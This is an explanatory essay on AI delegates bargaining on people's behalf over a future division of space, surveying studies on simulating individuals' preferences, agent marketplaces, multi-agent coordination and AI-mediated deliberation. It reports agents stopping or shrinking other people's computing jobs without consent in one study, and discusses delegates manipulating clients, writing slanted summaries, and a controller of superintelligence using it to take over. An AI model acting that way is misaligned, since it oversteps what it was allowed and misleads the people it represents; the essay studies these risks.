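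Forethought recommends building AI tools for deal-making before they are urgently needed, but warns that whoever controls superintelligence might use it to take over. To reduce the danger, providers could be barred from owning claims on space, outside auditors could test delegates in mock negotiations, and each person could have a second delegate from a rival company to check the first. These precautions wouldn't help much if all the delegates ran on one company's model or in data centres that one government could seize.

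### Privacy and persuasion

To bargain well, a delegate has to know the worst terms its client would accept, but the other side could exploit this information if it leaked. In the West and East example, a Westerner who wants quantity would accept anything above one distant galaxy in exchange for a nearby one. If the Easterner's delegate learned this, it could offer 1.1 distant galaxies instead of 4. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this kind of exploitation among the risks of letting AI agents deal with each other. Secure hardware and cryptography could prevent many leaks between delegates, but they offer less protection from a provider or government that controls the delegate, and a secret police could use a complete record of what each citizen wants, fears and would settle for.

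Persuasion may be harder to guard against than leaks. Shahidi and colleagues compare a good agent to a coach or therapist who helps people discover what they value. A person with no preference about galaxies could easily adopt the one her delegate suggests, and the delegate's provider would profit from suggesting whichever is cheapest to satisfy. Asking her to ratify the result is a weak safeguard if the delegate also wrote the summary she reads.

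Some protections are fairly easy to provide. People could record their wishes before talks begin, hear the case against each deal from an AI made by a different company than their delegate, and wait a year before approving anything permanent. If a person's answers change after many conversations with their delegate, an auditor could ask whether they learned something or merely gave in, though that would often be hard to tell, as it is when a friend persuades someone.

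### Present or considered wishes

Even a perfectly loyal delegate would have to decide whether to follow its client's present wishes or correct them for bias. People often demand much more to give something up than they would have paid to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. Suppose someone would pay 4 units for a galaxy but, once she owns it, refuses to sell for less than 10. If a buyer offers 7, a delegate that follows her present wishes rejects the offer, and one that corrects for the bias accepts it. Krier does not settle which kind of delegate people should want.

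A delegate that corrects a person's factual mistakes is easier to defend than one that acts on values the person does not yet hold. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and picks the wrong box, so he would thank a delegate that chose the other one. But suppose a devout woman wants to devote her two galaxies to worship, and her delegate predicts that ten years of study would end her faith. If it negotiates for the person she would become, it gives her share to someone she would now regard as lost. If it follows her present wishes, it may fill both galaxies with temples she later regrets.

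A reasonable rule would let the delegate correct a person's factual mistakes and tell her what values it predicts she will come to hold, but require her present consent before it acts on them. This would respect her more than acting on a forecast, and make it harder for a provider to pass off its own preferences as her better judgement. But people will sometimes make permanent choices they would have outgrown. Releasing space in stages would limit the damage, because the delegate could ask her again before each stage and she could choose differently for the remaining galaxies.

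## How well AI delegates represent people so far

The case for giving everyone an AI delegate depends on AI being able to learn what each person wants and bargain for it cheaply. Researchers have tested parts of this on survey answers, second-hand goods, clinic appointments and shared meals, but nobody has tested it on anything permanent.

### Predicting one person's answers

A delegate will often have to answer questions that its client never discussed with it. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a language model can do this for 1,052 American adults. Each person spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their life and opinions, then answered surveys and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the surveys and games, which showed how consistent each person was.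 The researchers then gave a model what each person had said, except the answers it had to predict, and told it to reply as that person.

The first version of the study used an OpenAI model, GPT-4o. A revision in November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5 and gave these results on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
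|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts, such as age, race and party | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and answers to other survey questions | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Researchers often report such results as a share of people's own consistency. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) cites a score of 85% on that measure for the 2024 version, and the revised version scores about 92%. But always picking the most common answer would score 75%, so it is more informative to say that the revised version closes about two thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

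The model was much worse at predicting how people divide money. In one game, a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. Others test trust and willingness to pay into a common pot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, and people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. Two hours of interview did not improve the predictions. Simulated players chose closer to the option that earns the most money than real people did. Of everything in the study, these games most resemble a division of space.

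Peng and colleagues are more pessimistic in general. They made "digital twins", models that imitate a particular person, by giving each model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. They compared twins and humans in 19 new studies on 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins scored 74.8% on a measure where 100% is a perfect match and random answers score 62.9%. Twins given only demographic facts scored 74.6%, and a model with no information about the person scored 73.4%. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the humans' averaged only 0.20. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of the model with no information than to those of the person it imitated.

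Park and colleagues found the reverse. Their best-informed simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with an uninformed simulation 64% of the time. Newer models probably don't explain the difference, since Peng's group also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and got no better results. The choice of questions may matter more. The two-hour interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten more. Many of Peng's questions had little to do with what the twins knew, and a question about what to do with a distant galaxy would be more like Peng's.

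### Whose wishes the models get wrong

In Peng and colleagues' studies, digital twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or more extreme political views. The Pew Research Center's experiment with synthetic polls also found uneven errors. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that they also exaggerated the differences between groups and made some answers look almost unanimous.

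Richer information about people seems to make predictions more evenly accurate across groups. When Park and colleagues used demographic facts alone, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted groups was 6.9 percentage points for education and 3.7 for income. With interviews and surveys combined, the gaps were 2.7 and 2.6, and people's own consistency varied between these groups by at least as much. The gap between political groups also fell, from 7.9 points to 5.2, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9.

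These results are encouraging, but the sample was rather favourable. Only 2.3% of the participants had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and all the interviews were in English. We can therefore infer little from the results about how well a model would represent a farmer in Niger. Three of the researchers founded a company that sells such simulations and a fourth holds shares in it, although they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed.

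Errors that delegates share matter more than random ones because they don't cancel out. Compared with their human counterparts, Peng's twins trusted other people more, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found targeted advertising less intrusive. If delegates had similar leanings, they might agree to let machines develop galaxies that many of their clients would rather leave alone, and these mistakes would all push the division in the same direction.

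### Delegates acting while their users are away

Survey experiments test prediction, but a delegate also has to act. On Habermolt, a public website, AI agents join discussions in their users' absence. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes and writes opinions for them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, analysed 140 discussions involving 159 agents.

Opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than opinions they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as alike. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. But if a delegate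 gives its model's usual answer whenever it lacks information, delegates could attribute the same wishes to millions of people who never expressed them.

Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email pointed them to the opinion most likely to misrepresent them. Only eight of the 91 users whose agents the site hosted ever revised an opinion. Many of the others probably never looked, though some may have been satisfied. People would presumably read a proposal about their galaxies more carefully than an email about a website, but asking them to approve each deal protects them only if they check it.

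### Better models, better terms

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the closest thing so far to a market run by personal delegates. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend and told Claude, in interviews of less than ten minutes, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system without consulting them. In the version whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the goods in person.

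The market ran in four parallel versions. In two of them, every employee's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each agent had an even chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees did not know about this difference.

People represented by Opus completed about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These are large differences, since the average price was about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38, to the same buyer, when Haiku did.

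People with weaker agents hardly noticed that they were getting worse terms. The better evidence for this is the fairness ratings. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people gave Opus deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, but with so few people, that split could be chance or a real preference.

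People who told their agents to bargain hard also asked for higher prices. Once Anthropic adjusted for this, the instruction had no significant effect on final prices. The choice of model mattered more than the client's instructions. The agents could also misjudge what their clients needed. One understood its client's taste but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

All of the participants were volunteers from one company, and all of the agents came from the same family of models. Other experiments broadly support the finding that models differ in bargaining skill:

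- *Consumer sales.* In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), larger versions of the Qwen model got better prices as both buyers and sellers. The seller's choice of model affected the outcome more than the buyer's.
- *Buying from suppliers.* *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) scores 18 models on how much of the available bargaining range they keep. Accepting the first offer scores 0.50. The weakest bargainer scored 0.596 and the strongest 0.811, although almost all negotiations ended in a deal.

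However, bigger or newer models do not always get better deals. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a link between size and success for Google's Gemini models, but no consistent link across all the models it tested. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates bargaining over supplies, the older, smaller GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per deal as a buyer, while the far more capable GPT-5.2 earned $2,059 and left more of the gains to the seller.

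A buyer whose agent split the gains evenly might call that fair, or might complain that the agent had given away their money. If some delegates split gains evenly and others take what they can, clients of the first kind will lose out whenever the two kinds negotiate. Equal computing budgets would therefore not be enough to make representation equal. Delegates might all have to use the same model with the same bargaining instructions, which would give enormous influence to whoever supplied it.

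### Many delegates, one shared resource

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each person had their own agent, and the agents had to share something, with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. The tests used five models and 77 simulated scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a clinic's calendar, and group meals or bookings. In each scenario, the users' requests competed but left room for compromise.

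Three of the settings produced these scores for two Claude models when team members could send each other messages:

| Setting and measure | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, share of best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue, share of best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, urgent patient seen and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

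For meals and bookings, the researchers measured whether the final order respected one person's special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator's orders did so about twice as often as the teams' orders. For the computing budget, teams without messages achieved only 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

Many of these failures came from inaction or bad timing rather than hard bargaining. As the number of people sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the meal setting, someone had nearly always sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but in roughly a third to a half of cases the agent ordered before the message reached it. But GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent about four to seven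 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

Simple changes helped a lot. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 71% to 95%, well above the coordinator's. When the software blocked an agent from ordering a meal until it had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs respected the request, compared with 45.5% when the runs were simply repeated. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent that ranked jobs by value let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not.

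The comparison favours the coordinator in one respect, because the researchers assigned each computing job a value, which gave a sensible agent a correct ranking to approximate. But there is no agreed ranking of a temple, a nature reserve and a trillion happy lives. A lead agent that ranked them would hold the kind of power that individual delegates are supposed to prevent.

Ownership is another difference. Nobody owned a fixed part of the computing budget, so any agent could use it up before the others acted. An agreement that first gave each person 2.5 galaxies would remove that particular problem. In the office market, people owned what they were selling, and agents found dozens of trades without a coordinator. The two experiments together fit the theoretical prediction that delegates are better at trading private shares than at managing a shared resource. However, the teams failed mostly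 through inattention, not because people hid their wishes.

Similar delegates can also interfere with each other by making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs if they spread their requests well. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6 on average. When each agent received a different number in its instructions, the average rose to 7.25, but it fell to about 5.1 when all nine received the same number. Gemini agents also benefited from different numbers, whereas Haiku agents all kept making the same choice. If billions of delegates ran on a few models, many might bid for the same galaxy and ignore an equally good one, unless the rules gave them a way to break ties.

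### Drafting a common statement

Other systems look for wording that a group can agree on, rather than bargaining for anyone. The best-known is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, published in 2024 and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The experiments took place in April and May 2023 with 5,734 UK residents, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). Participants wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted group statements, and another predicted how far each person would endorse them. The participants then criticized the chosen draft, and the machine revised it.

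*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest margin, since 50% would be a tie, but the machine can serve far more groups than human mediators can. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), written partly by the machine's developers, adds that groups were less divided afterwards. The first statements gave majority and minority views weight in proportion to their numbers, and the statements revised after the critiques gave minority views somewhat more than their proportional weight.

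Like the coordinator in *Worse Together*, the machine serves everyone at once, but the participants wrote their own opinions and criticisms. It therefore avoids most errors of prediction but takes up people's time. Some people may not want to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes another study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially if they already distrusted AI. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a critic who objects to the goal of consensus, arguing that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at it.

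Habermolt extends the approach to people who are absent. Their agents propose and rank statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. Low and colleagues compared this method with nine others in ten discussions, using two AI models as judges. Habermolt's method did best at producing statements that the agents recognized as their users' views. But the two judges rated these statements only 2.2 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (a finished policy).

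A prompt that demanded specific proposals scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether the agents' users would accept the results, so the trade-off between specificity and acceptability is less certain than the averages suggest. It is still plausible, because almost everyone could endorse a statement that space should benefit all of humanity, but that statement would not settle who gets Andromeda. Mediation looks more useful for finding rules that nearly everyone accepts, such as a ban on torture, than for dividing what remains.

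### From bicycles to galaxies

Delegates can already do useful work when little is at stake. A bad deal cost Anthropic's volunteers only a few dollars. Most of them wanted to take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

In a permanent division, people with weak delegates would lose far more than the employees did, and would be even less likely to notice. In the office market, an Opus seller's advantage over a Haiku seller was about 13% of the average price. If a delegate lost 13% of its client's 2.5 galaxies, that person would lose about a third of a galaxy, or about 30 billion stars, with no second round in which to make up the loss.

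Larger stakes would also change how people behave. The volunteers were colleagues with money from their employer, and Anthropic says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Companies and governments bidding for galaxies would be much tougher opponents. The experiments were also small, with 52 agents in the largest clinic and 159 in Habermolt. Participation dropped between 4 and 16 agents, which is a reason for caution about relying on 8 billion.

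On the other hand, people could afford to prepare much better for a decision this large. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games. Paying everyone on Earth the same amount would cost about $480 billion, or 0.4% of the world's yearly output. Even at $250 per galaxy, $60 is less than a tenth of what one person's equal share would be worth. People could also choose to be interviewed again before every important decision, and the fixes that rescued failing teams were mostly cheap.

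Better models should help too, but perhaps least in predicting how people share money. Park and colleagues suggest that records of people's behavior, such as their everyday computer use, might improve these predictions. A delegate could learn from these records how generous its client is with friends or strangers, but they would contain few decisions like permanently giving up a galaxy.
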